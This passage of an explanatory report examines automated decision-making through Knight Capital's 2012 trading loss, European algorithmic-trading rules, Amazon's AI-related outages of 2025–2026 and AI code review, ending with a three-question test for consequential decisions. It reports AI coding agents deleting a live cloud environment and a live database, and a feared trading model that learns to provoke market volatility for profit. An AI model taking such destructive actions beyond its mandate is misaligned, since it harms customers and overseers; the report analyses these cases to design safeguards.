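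Someone then had to decide when to disconnect the router. Each extra minute cost about $10 million on average, but the router normally carried at least 1% of US share trading, and disconnecting it would also have interrupted genuine customers' orders. A technician who hasn't yet found the fault may well hesitate to do that. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

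### What the market access rule required

The SEC had adopted a rule for this kind of problem in November 2010, and Knight had to comply from July 2011. Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule, applies to brokers that have direct access to an exchange or provide it to others. It requires them to reject certain orders before those orders reach the market (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011).

The checks must be automated in nearly every case. In *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), SEC staff allow manual checks for an order that a floor broker takes by telephone, writes on paper and trades by hand. If any electronic system is used to help carry out the trade, the broker needs automated checks.

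| The rule requires a broker to | What the SEC found at Knight |
|---|---|
| Block orders that would exceed a pre-set credit or capital threshold for a customer or the firm | Limits for some groups and accounts, but no firm-wide threshold that could stop orders |
| Block erroneous orders, including duplicates and those with an abnormal price or size | Checks before orders reached the router, but inadequate ones inside it |
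| Keep the financial controls under its own direct and exclusive control | No violation |
| Review the controls at least once a year | Reviews that never considered a malfunction in the router |
| Have its chief executive certify each year that the controls comply | A certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply |

The router most obviously lacked a check comparing the orders leaving it with the orders that had entered it. This check would have worked much like the equivalence checker in chip design. Its designers would not have needed to predict how the router might fail, because 1,000 shares going in and 50,000 coming out is an error whatever the cause.

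Knight had one price check, which stopped the router from bidding more than 9.5% above the best offer or selling more than 9.5% below the best bid. The check did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened and were headed for the opening auction, as the 212 orders were. Even if it had covered them, it would have missed a lot, because a 6% price move would have passed. In 75 stocks, Knight accounted for more than a fifth of trading volume and contributed to price moves of over 5%.

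The drafting error in the chief executive's certificate was accidental. The chief executive and the eight senior employees whose own certifications supported it all believed that it covered what the rule required. The reviews behind the certificate were a bigger problem. In them, Knight had largely listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked. Even with the right wording, the chief executive would have certified controls that did not comply with the rule.

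Knight also had an earlier warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend disaster drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

The SEC penalised Knight for inadequate risk controls, not simply for having a bug. The market access rule requires controls "reasonably designed" to manage risk, and the SEC dated Knight's violation from July 2011, more than a year before the loss. Knight settled for $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, and agreed to hire an independent consultant. This was the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule. The law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* pointed out that the SEC had not yet issued formal guidance, so other brokers had to learn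 from the case what the rule covered.

The rule gives no figure for the capital threshold. SEC staff say choosing one takes "reasonable business judgment", and that a broker should be able to show why it picked the number. At Knight's average pace, a threshold of $100 million would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds. A lower one would have stopped it sooner but would also block more legitimate trades on a busy day. Setting the threshold is a consequential decision about how much the firm is prepared to lose, and a person can take time to make it because only the enforcement, which is a calculation, has to happen at trading speed.

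### Europe's more detailed rules

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known in the industry as RTS 6, covers similar subjects in much more detail. Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU.

Before an algorithm trades, RTS 6 requires the firm to test it in an environment separate from the live one. Someone designated by senior management must authorise each new algorithm and substantial update, and the firm must record who made a change and who approved it. Knight would have needed a named approver for its July installation, though an approver who didn't check all eight servers would have missed the error too.

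RTS 6 also requires a repeated execution throttle, which switches the trading system off after a set number of repetitions until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This is probably the most direct remedy for a loop like Power Peg's, which kept Knight's router trading until somebody intervened.

Firms must also have a "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, calls it essential in *Kill functionality* (2017). But Knight was making over a thousand trades a second, so cancelling the orders still waiting would have left it with most of its unwanted shares, and the router would have kept sending new orders. RTS 6 therefore has separate requirements for shutting down an algorithm, which a firm must be able to do without disrupting the market.

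The trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk function that doesn't report to that trader must both monitor trading in real time. Their systems must raise an alert within five seconds. At its average rate, Knight made about 7,400 trades and lost about $850,000 in that time, a loss it could easily have survived if someone had then acted. So that someone can act, the rules also require compliance staff to have access to the kill function or be in contact at all times with a person who does.

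For the yearly review, RTS 6 requires a report that the risk function writes, internal auditors check and senior management approves. The American rule requires certification by the chief executive. Each arrangement affects who is accountable when a system fails.

RTS 6 distinguishes algorithms that decide what to buy or sell from those that determine how to carry out the order. Its testing rules mainly cover software that can reach the market by itself. An algorithm that only makes investment decisions is exempt from them if people then carry out the trades without automation.

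Human approval alone does not exempt a trade from these rules. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), ESMA counts a trade as algorithmic if software set the price, timing or quantity, even if a trader had to authorise the order before it went out. The CJEU reasoned similarly in SCHUFA, looking at what determined the outcome.

### The Nordic flash crash

In May 2022, share prices in the Nordic countries fell suddenly after a trader at Citigroup in London made a typing error. The trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but created one worth $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked part of it. The rest went to an algorithm that began selling it in slices and had sold about $1.4 billion of shares across Europe by the time the trader cancelled the order.

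Unlike Knight, Citigroup had a person in the loop for the order that caused the trouble. A pop-up warned the trader, but the trader could dismiss it without reading all the alerts it contained. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which fined Citigroup in 2024, found that the bank had no hard block that would have rejected the entire basket.

ESMA and national regulators responded by checking firms' pre-trade controls across the EU in 2024. Most firms had built such controls into their trading, but ESMA found that practices often differed and were "not always robust". Its non-binding 2026 briefing distinguishes hard blocks from soft ones. A soft block warns the trader, who can override it, preferably only after a deliberate step such as retyping the order. A trader can't get around a hard block by changing the limit or splitting the order.

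ESMA also expects firms to check the running total of child orders against the parent order, to prevent loops. Power Peg's counter performed this check until 2005.

### Harm within the limits

Better blocks would have stopped Knight's router and Citigroup's basket, because both errors were enormous. Size limits do less to stop a strategy that harms other people through many small orders. Suppose a firm caps each order at $100,000, keeps every price within 2% of the market and limits its total position to $50 million. A program could place hundreds of small buy orders that are not meant to be filled, sell at a higher price once other traders react to the apparent demand, and cancel any unfilled buy orders. This is a form of market manipulation called layering, and every order in it could pass all three checks.

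Firms have to look for manipulation separately. RTS 6 allows surveillance systems to raise alerts on the following trading day. Testing before launch could catch some manipulative strategies earlier, but not every firm uses it that way. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found adequate pre-trade controls at all of them, but some considered misconduct more in post-trade surveillance than in testing. In certain cases it was also unclear who was responsible for the controls.

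A firm's limits also cover only its own trades. If 50 firms each have a cap of $50 million and each sells $40 million of the same shares in the same minute, the market has to absorb $2 billion of selling even though no firm has broken its limit. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warns that more advanced AI trading strategies could make this more likely by leading firms to hold similar positions and react similarly under stress. In April 2026 the Bank told Parliament that it was simulating AI risks, including this herding (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

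Exchanges have some protection against herding. A circuit breaker pauses trading in a share when its price moves too far, whoever caused the move, but it acts only after the price has moved.

According to News Sniffer's *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit*, the Bank was concerned that a model might learn that extreme volatility benefits the firm it trades for, and then act in ways that set off or amplify large price moves. The fault would lie in the objective, as in the examples from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, because a reward based only on profit gives no weight to market stability. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own regulator, lists poorly designed reward functions among the risks of AI agents in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), along with agents that act without human approval or beyond the authority their user intended.

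These regulators were mostly warning about the future. FINRA found that its member firms most often used generative AI to summarize documents and extract information from them. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) concluded that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would threaten the whole system, but that the risks were likely to grow, "potentially rapidly".

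According to ESMA, some firms already use a machine-learning model, sometimes a generative one, to produce signals to buy or sell. A conventional algorithm then turns these signals into orders, often with no person involved. Pre-set limits are most useful in this arrangement, because a cap on the conventional algorithm works just as well when nobody can explain the model's signal.

The limits may need more attention when the model keeps changing. ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting after they retrain a model, and warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. The EU's AI Act does not currently class AI trading as high-risk, so it does not fill this gap.

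By June 2026 the Bank of England was researching kill switches for AI trading agents, according to the OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026). A kill switch would suit a case like Knight's, where one firm's system has plainly gone wrong, but it's harder to use against herding. Algorithmic trading firms make many of the offers to buy that other investors rely on, so if many of these firms switched off while prices were falling, sellers would have even fewer buyers.

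ESMA recommends that, where feasible, firms measure during the day how far their own orders are moving the market and adjust their limits to match. A firm that did this could slow down when its selling began to push prices lower, even if it was far below its cap. But it would still be measuring only its own effect, and in the example of the 50 firms, each might find that its $40 million had made very little difference.

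## Amazon's coding agent and the cloud outage of December 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies. In mid-December 2025, its engineers let an AI agent change a live system itself, whereas people had installed the code that led to Knight Capital's losses. The agent, Kiro, can write code and run commands, and AWS sells it as well as using it. The system, Cost Explorer, shows customers what they are spending on AWS. It went down in one part of mainland China, where customers could probably manage without it for a while. The outage became well known because Amazon and the Financial Times, which broke the story, disagreed about whether AI was to blame.

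### Two accounts of the same outage

The Financial Times spoke to four people familiar with the matter for its article *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*. Amazon published a reply on its website the next day, 20 February 2026.

| | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | Kiro determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment" | Someone had misconfigured a role, the setting that determines what a user may do |
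| Scale | A 13-hour interruption to a system used by customers | A "brief" interruption to one service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
| The part AI played | Engineers let the agent make the changes without a second person's approval | None in particular, because the same thing could happen with any tool or with manual work |
| Other incidents | An earlier outage involved Amazon Q Developer, an older AI assistant | The claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false" |

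These accounts conflict less than the argument suggests. In its reply, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted anything. It also didn't dispute the figure of 13 hours, which most people would not consider brief. Amazon had told the Financial Times that "in both instances, this was user error" and that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". So there probably was a second incident, and the dispute is over whether it was serious enough to count.

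Amazon also called it a coincidence that AI tools were involved. The misconfigured role made the deletion possible, and an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, but that doesn't explain the decision to delete it. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures, so outsiders can't check the claim.

### How a repair became a deletion

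An environment is the collection of servers, settings and connections that a program runs on. Deleting and rebuilding one is often a sensible repair, because settings change over time and building a fresh copy from a written description may be quicker than finding the setting that is wrong. Rebuilding a test environment inconveniences hardly anyone, but if the environment is live, customers lose the service until the new copy works.

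Neither account includes the instructions Kiro received, but a made-up example shows how a request for a repair could lead to a deletion. Suppose changing a setting has a 70% chance of fixing a fault and causes no downtime, while deleting and rebuilding the service has a 95% chance and takes it down for 13 hours. An agent that considers only the chance of success will choose the rebuild. If it subtracts two points for every hour of downtime, the rebuild scores 69 and the settings change scores 70, so it will choose the settings change. As with the two chip layouts, the result depends on a weight that no one may have thought to set. The agent would also need a realistic estimate of the downtime. If it expected ten minutes, it would still choose the rebuild.

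Safeguards should have stopped Kiro before it acted on such a plan. By default, it asks its user for authorisation before taking any action, though users configure which actions it can take, an AWS spokesperson told TechRadar in *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Employees told the Financial Times that a second person would normally have had to approve the change too. According to Gizmodo, two people usually approve Kiro's proposals.

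The employees said AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave the tools that person's permissions. Amazon said the engineer in December had "broader permissions than expected", which it called "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". With those permissions, Kiro could make the change without a second approval.

It is less clear what happened to the first safeguard. A senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests that nobody was confirming each step. If the engineer confirmed the deletion, a person was in the loop and approved a bad plan, but if the engineer had switched confirmations off, a person was on the loop at most.

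Inherited permissions are risky even when nobody has misconfigured them. A company may allow an engineer to delete a live environment because an emergency could one day require it, and trust the engineer not to do so otherwise. That restraint isn't written into the role. An agent that inherits the role may not share the engineer's caution, so it might consider deletion whenever something needs fixing.

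An agent can also be wrong about which environment it is working in. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. Because of a small setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation could not distinguish what was real from what was safe to delete. It destroyed the live site, including a database with years of course material, instead of clearing away duplicates. AWS support staff helped Grigorev recover the data. He later wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had removed safety checks by letting it both make and execute the changes.

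In that case the plan to delete duplicates was reasonable. A reviewer who saw only the plan would probably have approved it, so a useful approval request would have needed to name the database and show that it was live.

### Writing, merging and acting

Newly written code usually doesn't affect customers right away, though people often discuss "AI-written code" as if writing it were the dangerous part. Programmers usually work on a private copy and propose their changes in a pull request, which colleagues can review before anyone merges it into the shared code. The software reaches customers later, in a separate step called deployment.

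| Stage | What the agent changes | How to undo a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | A private copy of the code | Throw the copy away |
| Merging | The code that the whole team shares | Reverse the change, unless colleagues have already built on it |
| Acting on a live system | What customers are using, through a deployment or a direct command | Restore the earlier state, if it still exists |

Code review normally happens just before merging. A direct command to a live system can bypass it, because there may be no pull request to review. If Kiro deleted the Cost Explorer environment this way, even an excellent review of its code would not have prevented the deletion.

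An agent can also contribute to an outage by giving a person bad advice, even if it writes no code and runs no commands. Amazon said this happened in one of its outages the following March.

### The retail outages of March 2026

The March outages hit Amazon's online shop. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports four high-severity incidents in one week. For nearly six hours during the longest, customers could not complete purchases, see their account details or check prices. Amazon attributed that outage to an erroneous "software code deployment".

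Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, asked engineers to attend a weekly meeting that is normally optional. The briefing note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months with a "high blast radius", meaning each did widespread damage, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, along with new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". By the time of the meeting, the note no longer mentioned AI-assisted changes, writes Roytburg, citing the newspaper, which had seen both versions.

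The Financial Times also reported that, under Treadwell's note, junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer's approval for any AI-assisted change. Other outlets then reported this as a new rule, including Ars Technica in *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Treadwell also promised "controlled friction" for deployments to the most critical parts of the shop, according to internal documents obtained by CNBC.

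On 11 March, Amazon published a second correction, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said that AWS was not involved, and that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false.

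Both counts may be right, because they cover different things. The briefing note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, according to Roytburg, while Amazon counted outages from about one week. "AI-assisted changes" is also a much broader category than "AI-written code".

The sign-off rule is harder to reconcile. Amazon may have dropped the plan, or it may have considered the requirement already in place. It is unclear whether the rule ever took effect as the newspaper described it.

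Amazon's claim that the cause of the wiki incident was "unrelated to AI" seems too strong. An engineer who read the outdated wiki directly could have made the same mistake, but might have noticed the page's date or a reference to a system that no longer exists. An AI tool's answer can leave those clues out. Amazon also acknowledged that its systems had let the error have "broader impact than it should have", which would be a problem with or without an AI tool.

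### What senior sign-off would have caught

In December, a second engineer would very likely have questioned a request to delete a live environment, even without much seniority, just by knowing that customers were using it. But according to the employees, AWS engineers already normally needed a second approval, and the permissions let the deletion go ahead without one. A new approval rule would have the same weakness unless the system blocked the command until someone else had approved it.

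After the December outage, AWS introduced staff training and "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the live system. The review could stop a deletion if a colleague has to approve the specific command, but not if the colleague approves only the access and the agent decides to delete something later.

In the wiki incident, an experienced engineer might have known the advice was wrong. But someone who asks an AI tool a question and then types the command by hand may not think of the result as an AI-assisted change, and Netflix's disclosure rules have the same weakness.

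The rule may not have covered the six-hour outage. If people wrote the faulty software without AI, which is consistent with Amazon's account, a rule about AI-assisted changes would not have required a senior engineer to approve it. It would make more sense to base the requirement on how much damage a change could do, since a faulty change is just as harmful when a person wrote it.

Sign-off also works badly for errors that look like good code. David Loker, head of AI at the code-review company CodeRabbit, told Nolan about an AI assistant whose code appeared perfectly valid but relied on false assumptions about the company's system. The code might have passed a quick review, and it would have taken down the live database. A senior engineer who knows the system well is the right person to catch such an error, but only if given enough time to think. *Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Fails* (Hembree,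 2026) reports that Amazon's own top security engineer has argued that human approval breaks down when people have to give it repeatedly.

### Narrower permissions, staged release and rollback

The most direct remedy for the December outage would have been to give Kiro its own role, with its own permissions. To repair Cost Explorer, the agent might have needed only to read the logs and settings, make changes in a test copy and propose commands for the live system. Without permission to delete anything live, it could still have recommended a rebuild, but a person would have had to carry it out. This restriction would have worked regardless of how the agent weighed downtime.

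Narrow permissions have a drawback, because an agent that can't change the live system can't repair it overnight. Engineers who keep running into refusals will ask for wider permissions, and may keep them after the job is done. It is also hard to separate safe commands from dangerous ones by type. For example, setting the number of running servers to zero deletes nothing, but customers still lose the service.

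A staged release limits the damage from a bad change by sending it to a few customers first. Suppose an online shop releases a faulty version to all its customers and withdraws it after six hours. If it had released that version to only 1% of customers and withdrawn it after ten minutes, the total time customers lost would have been 3,600 times smaller.

Engineers can rebuild an environment in stages too. They create the new one beside the old one, move 1% of the customers across, and then move the rest if nothing goes wrong. They delete the old environment last, perhaps after a few days. The company pays for two environments in the meantime, but it can return to the old one until the final step. A rule against deleting a live environment before its replacement works would probably have prevented the December outage while still letting Kiro choose a rebuild.

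Automatic rollback restores the previous version when a measurement such as the error rate passes a limit. It doesn't wait for a person to find the fault, so it suits a bad deployment like the one Amazon described in March. The public accounts don't explain why that outage lasted nearly six hours, so it is hard to know how much time a rollback would have saved.

In the December outage, rollback would have done little once the environment was gone, because no earlier version remained to switch back to. Recovery then depends on backups or on finishing the rebuild. Rolling back can also make matters worse, as it did at Knight, so a company needs to test the rollback as well as the release. It also needs to measure whether results are correct, because a cost report that loads quickly but shows the wrong totals may never trigger a limit on errors.

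If the engineer in the wiki incident made the change through the normal deployment system, a staged release could have contained it. If the engineer typed a command that acted on the whole shop at once, only a limit on the command itself would have helped.

### Reviewing AI-written code in late 2026

At Anthropic, the team that makes Claude Code wants the least human review time that doesn't raise incidents or reverts (merged changes that someone later has to undo), as Wang (2026) explains in *How the Claude Code team does code review*. Its goal is to involve at most one person per pull request, according to Human Coders News' *Comment l'équipe Claude Code revoit un code* (2026). Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes about 90% of the code. The process includes several checks, which the programmer paddo (2026) summarises in *Claude Reviewing Claude*:

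- Claude runs the tests, and a separate session reviews the change without the history of the first.
- Several agents look for bugs at the same time, and other agents vote on which findings to report.
- A security review blocks the merge while any of its findings remain open.
- Automatic tests block the merge if they fail.
- A classifier reads the change and determines how many people must approve it, starting from zero.

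Anthropic can therefore ship some changes without requiring anyone to read them. The engineer who merges a change is still responsible for it, under the slogan "You land it, you own it". If the classifier wrongly puts a risky change in the lowest tier, the change may reach users without any human review.

Between June and September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled and the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, but the total number of reverts may have grown. For example, a team that goes from reverting 5% of 1,000 merged changes to reverting 3% of 2,000 goes from 50 reverts to 60. The revert count also leaves out faults that nobody noticed.

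Anthropic's team has found that nobody keeps a complete picture of the code in their head, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). InfoQ also describes a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, which no human reviewer would have the patience for. But someone has to understand a good deal of the product to notice when a change passes every test and still suits the product badly.

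All the automated reviewers in this process are Claude, so they may share the blind spots of the Claude session that wrote the code. In paddo's work, a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. These figures come from one programmer's logs, and the 51 changes may have been riskier than average. Still, they suggest that a different model is worth adding, even if it isn't a fully independent check.

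Agents commonly check their own work. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a CodeRabbit-sponsored survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of respondents, 47% said their organizations relied on AI agents to review code that the same agents had written. Only 14% said their organizations had clear standards for reviewing AI-generated code and applied them consistently.

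Some programmers have argued for not reading the code at all. In July 2026 Robert C. Martin, who wrote the programming guide *Clean Code*, said he read none of the code his agents wrote and instead surrounded them with "extreme constraints", including several kinds of test. Seemann (2026), in *Releasing AI-generated software*, notes that Martin has since retreated from part of this approach. Seemann first asked how anyone could know that unread code was correct, but then conceded that reading code had never caught every error either.

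Marc Brooker, a senior engineer at AWS, makes a more moderate case on the podcast SE Radio (2026). He wants engineers to put their effort into a specification that guides both the code and its tests, so that they don't have to rely on reading every line. Some of these tests check a rule, such as "a customer's total never falls when a charge is added", against many generated inputs. This is a strong check on the code, but as in the braking example, it won't catch a mistake that the code and the tests share.

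Amazon has moved away from judging engineers by how much they use AI. In February the Financial Times reported that Amazon had a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) includes an October memo that calls measures such as AI usage and the number of code changes "deeply flawed" because they are disconnected from what matters. According to the memo, these measures should still track useful results for some time, but a team that treats lines of code as a target may produce needlessly complicated software.

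Kathy Kam, who leads engineering for Kiro, told Doerrfeld (2026), for *One engineer, 50 agents*, that one engineer may have as many as 50 agents running at once. Kam's team sorts its choices by how hard they are to undo. Amazon calls a choice that is easy to undo a "two-way door" and one that is very hard to undo a "one-way door". The team releases optional add-ons for Kiro quickly, but takes more care over how Kiro handles memory, because customers will come to depend on it.

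Kam's examples are about product design, but engineers would have to sort individual commands in the same way for an agent with access to a live system. Cost Explorer is a reporting tool, and most changes to it are probably easy to reverse. A team that classified whole projects instead might reasonably give an agent a lot of freedom there, which would include permission to delete the environment.

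## A test for telling decisions from calculations

The judges in the SCHUFA case, the engineers behind ISO 26262 and Netflix each had a narrower problem than telling decisions from calculations in general. Their answers still fit together, along with the lessons of the processor, Knight Capital and the Amazon outage, into a test of three questions. The test is a synthesis, and none of these organisations uses it as a whole. A choice is a consequential decision if the answer to all three questions is yes:

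1. Did the system settle something that its instructions left open? It did if two competent people could have followed the same instructions, with the same facts and no mistakes, and reached different results.
2. Does its output in practice fix what happens next? It does if one of the other results would have gone through just as easily.
3. Does the result materially affect people, money or safety? It does if the difference between the possible results would matter to someone.

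A company should apply the questions to each use of a tool separately, because the same program may perform calculations at one firm and make decisions at another. Engineers determine the tool confidence level in ISO 26262 the same way.

A "no" on this test doesn't mean that a choice is safe. Knight Capital's customers had specified how many shares they wanted, so the router had no decision to make about quantity, and most of its 4 million trades were calculation errors. Catching that kind of failure requires an error check. The test is meant for the gap in ISO 26262, where a tool's output is correct but still a poor choice.

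### What the instructions leave open

A system can do something its instructions never mention without settling an open question. Design Conductor's final processor had a fast multiplier and determined early whether a branch would jump, and Krishna and colleagues note that neither feature appeared in the brief. But the brief's goal was the highest CoreMark score, and the agent could build different versions and measure them. Two good engineers with enough time would probably have ended up with similar features, but their processors might have differed in power consumption, because one engineer might have assumed that a small processor should also use little power. The later brief for an encryption circuit ruled out that assumption by specifying that power and area did not matter.

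Sometimes a brief leaves a question open on purpose. For a circuit that adds numbers, Krishna and colleagues told the agent that the number of pipeline stages was "of your choice", which shows that a person had noticed the question, but the agent still made the decision when it picked 11. At the circuit's clock rate of 896 MHz, an addition takes about 12.3 nanoseconds to pass through 11 stages. A hypothetical six-stage version at 600 MHz would deliver each result in 10 nanoseconds but complete a third fewer additions per second. The better choice depends on whether the rest of the chip has to wait for each result.

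The brief for VerTQ, the language-model accelerator, ruled out any error-handling logic. That may be fine in a demonstration but could be serious in a car, one of the uses Krishna and colleagues have in mind. A person had already made this decision, so the agent was only following instructions when it left the logic out.

The test works only if the instructions come from people. *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) describes a project in which a human set the goals at each stage, proposed directions such as having the processor start several instructions at once, approved the work and decided when to stop. In some of the work, an AI model acting as an orchestrator gave other models tasks that specified the idea to try, the files to change and the criteria for accepting the result. Such a task leaves a model little to decide. But if the orchestrator's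 instructions counted, a company could get any decision classed as a calculation by having one model write a precise brief for another.

Default settings raise a similar problem. A default weight should count as an instruction only if someone responsible for the product knew about it and accepted it. Otherwise it is only the tool vendor's guess.

### What happens after the output

The CJEU judged SCHUFA's score by how often banks followed it. An engineer may have good reason to follow a design tool just as often, so it helps to ask what would have happened if the tool had ranked a different layout first. The engineer is deciding if they would have sent that layout back, but their approval makes no difference if it would have gone to the factory too.

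A company can test a reviewer by occasionally swapping the top two layouts and seeing whether the reviewer notices, provided someone removes the swapped layout before tape-out. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that British law similarly treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". A reviewer who would have approved anything is hardly meaningfully involved. Automated trading may have no reviewer at all.

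### What makes the difference material

Colorado's law mainly concerns a person's access to things like jobs, loans and housing. Netflix's approval rules also protect people who never deal with the software, such as a performer whose face it copies. For a cloud service, the people affected are the customers who lose access to it.

A choice's importance depends on how much its possible results differ, so not every choice about a dangerous product is important. In a braking chip, for example, a wire might run to the left or right of a block with no effect on speed, power or reliability.

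The effect can also come well before any final outcome. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) discusses a Dutch government system that produced risk reports on people who might be committing welfare fraud. The court agreed that submitting a report had a significant effect on the person, though no legal effect. It did not rule on whether this met the GDPR's full definition of an automated decision, but it considered the effect when judging whether the legislation violated the right to private life. Being singled out for investigation can therefore be material, even if the investigators find nothing.

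### Eight choices

| Choice | Left open? | Fixes what happens next? | Material difference? | Consequential decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing a wire on a chip | No, if the tool has a score and limits to follow | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Trading speed for power with no weight given | Yes | Yes, if nobody compares the layouts | Yes, in battery life | Yes |
| Removing noise from a rendered frame | No, the scene determines the right picture | Usually | Rarely | No |
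| Generating a face for a finished film | Yes | Yes, if another face would have passed | Possibly, if it resembles someone | Yes, as a precaution |
| Sending one small order to fill a customer's request | No, if the request and the program's settings determine it | Yes, once the exchange matches it | Rarely | No |
| Raising a trading limit | Yes, unless a person set a rule for it | Yes, from the next order | Yes, in how much the firm can lose | Yes |
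| Refactoring code | Yes, in how to arrange it | Yes, once it goes live | No, if it behaves as before | No |
| Deleting a live environment to repair a fault | Yes, if the request was only to repair it | Yes, if the agent can run the command | Yes, in lost service | Yes |

The generated face is hard to classify because a director may have looked at it and liked it. Suppose the tool offers one face for a frightened passer-by and the director approves it. The tool has chosen the face, because the director would probably have approved another just as easily. If the director rejects 19 faces and keeps the twentieth, the director has made the choice. A lead character would probably get that kind of attention, and Netflix's rules, as reproduced by TV Technology, require written approval for generated main characters anyway.

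It may also be impossible to tell whether the face matters. Most viewers will forget a passer-by, but nobody can rule out a resemblance to a living person by looking at the picture, so the table lists the face as a decision. The same face on a moodboard would not be final, because the production could still discard it.

Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does. If an agent does only that, customers have no reason to care which arrangement it picked. But suppose a billing program rounds each charge to the nearest cent before adding them up, and the agent, while simplifying the code, makes it add the charges first and round the total. A customer with 1,000 charges of 0.4 cents used to pay nothing and now pays $4.

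If the agent didn't notice, it has made an error. The case is harder if the agent notices that the old program has been giving away $4. It could keep the fault or fix it, and the instruction "tidy up this code" doesn't clearly settle which. The routine job then includes a decision about what customers pay, and the person who requested the job may never find out. The "no" in the table is therefore correct only if someone has good evidence that the program behaves as before.

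### Whether a machine can decide at all

Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can decide anything. John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that running a program is not enough to give a machine understanding. On that view, a chip-design tool does not understand the options it chooses between. Daniel Dennett argued in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that we can reasonably credit a system with beliefs and goals if doing so reliably predicts its behaviour, as it does with a chess computer.

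Other writers avoid the problem by using a definition that requires much less. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) defines a decision as the output of a computational procedure, so a spam filter makes one about every email. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) focus more on where a program's behaviour comes from. Programmers usually write the logic in advance, but an application built around language-model agents can work out what to do in situations that nobody listed. An engineer can observe that difference without knowing whether the agent understands anything.

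The three questions don't depend on who is right. Suppose a company tossed a coin instead of using its design tool to choose between layouts A and B, and manufactured whichever came up. The instructions leave the choice open, the toss determines which layout is made, and the layout affects the battery life buyers get. Hardly anyone would say that the coin made a decision, but the company still needs to know that no person chose the layout.

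For the deletion at Amazon, the test likewise depends on whether the engineer's instructions left the choice to delete open, and whether anyone who might have refused the command saw it before it ran. It doesn't require settling whether Kiro or its user was to blame.

### How a tool crosses the line without new code

A tool can go from calculating to deciding without any change to its code. Colorado law partly covers this. It defines a substantial modification as a deliberate change to a system that materially alters its intended, documented, advertised, configured or contracted use, so a new configuration can be enough. But the definition doesn't cover cases where people come to rely on a tool without deliberately changing anything.

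A design tool's choices can become decisions when an agent gains permission to run commands it could previously only propose, because its output then takes effect instead of serving as advice. Luo and Leon-Garcia suggest writing down what an application may do in a "behavioral envelope", which separate software then enforces, so that safety doesn't depend on the agent limiting its own actions. An engineer can spot a problem by checking the system's log for actions that used to need a person's approval and now happen without it.

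Someone may also remove a check on the tool's output, as Knight Capital did when it moved the router's share counter. A company can detect a missing check by comparing the number of layouts that left the design tool with the number of reports from the checker. If 400 layouts left last month and only 380 have a report, 20 went unchecked. A checker that hasn't rejected anything for months is also worth inspecting, because it may have stopped working.

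Users may stop questioning the output even when they are still formally required to check it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* quotes a warning that people often "rubber stamp" what an algorithm has prepared because they lack the time, context or skills to do more. It adds that some may follow the computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility. Review time is a more useful sign of this than the number of rejected outputs, which may also fall because the tool has improved. If the average review drops from 12 minutes to 40 seconds and the designs are no simpler, the reviewers have probably stopped reading the reports.

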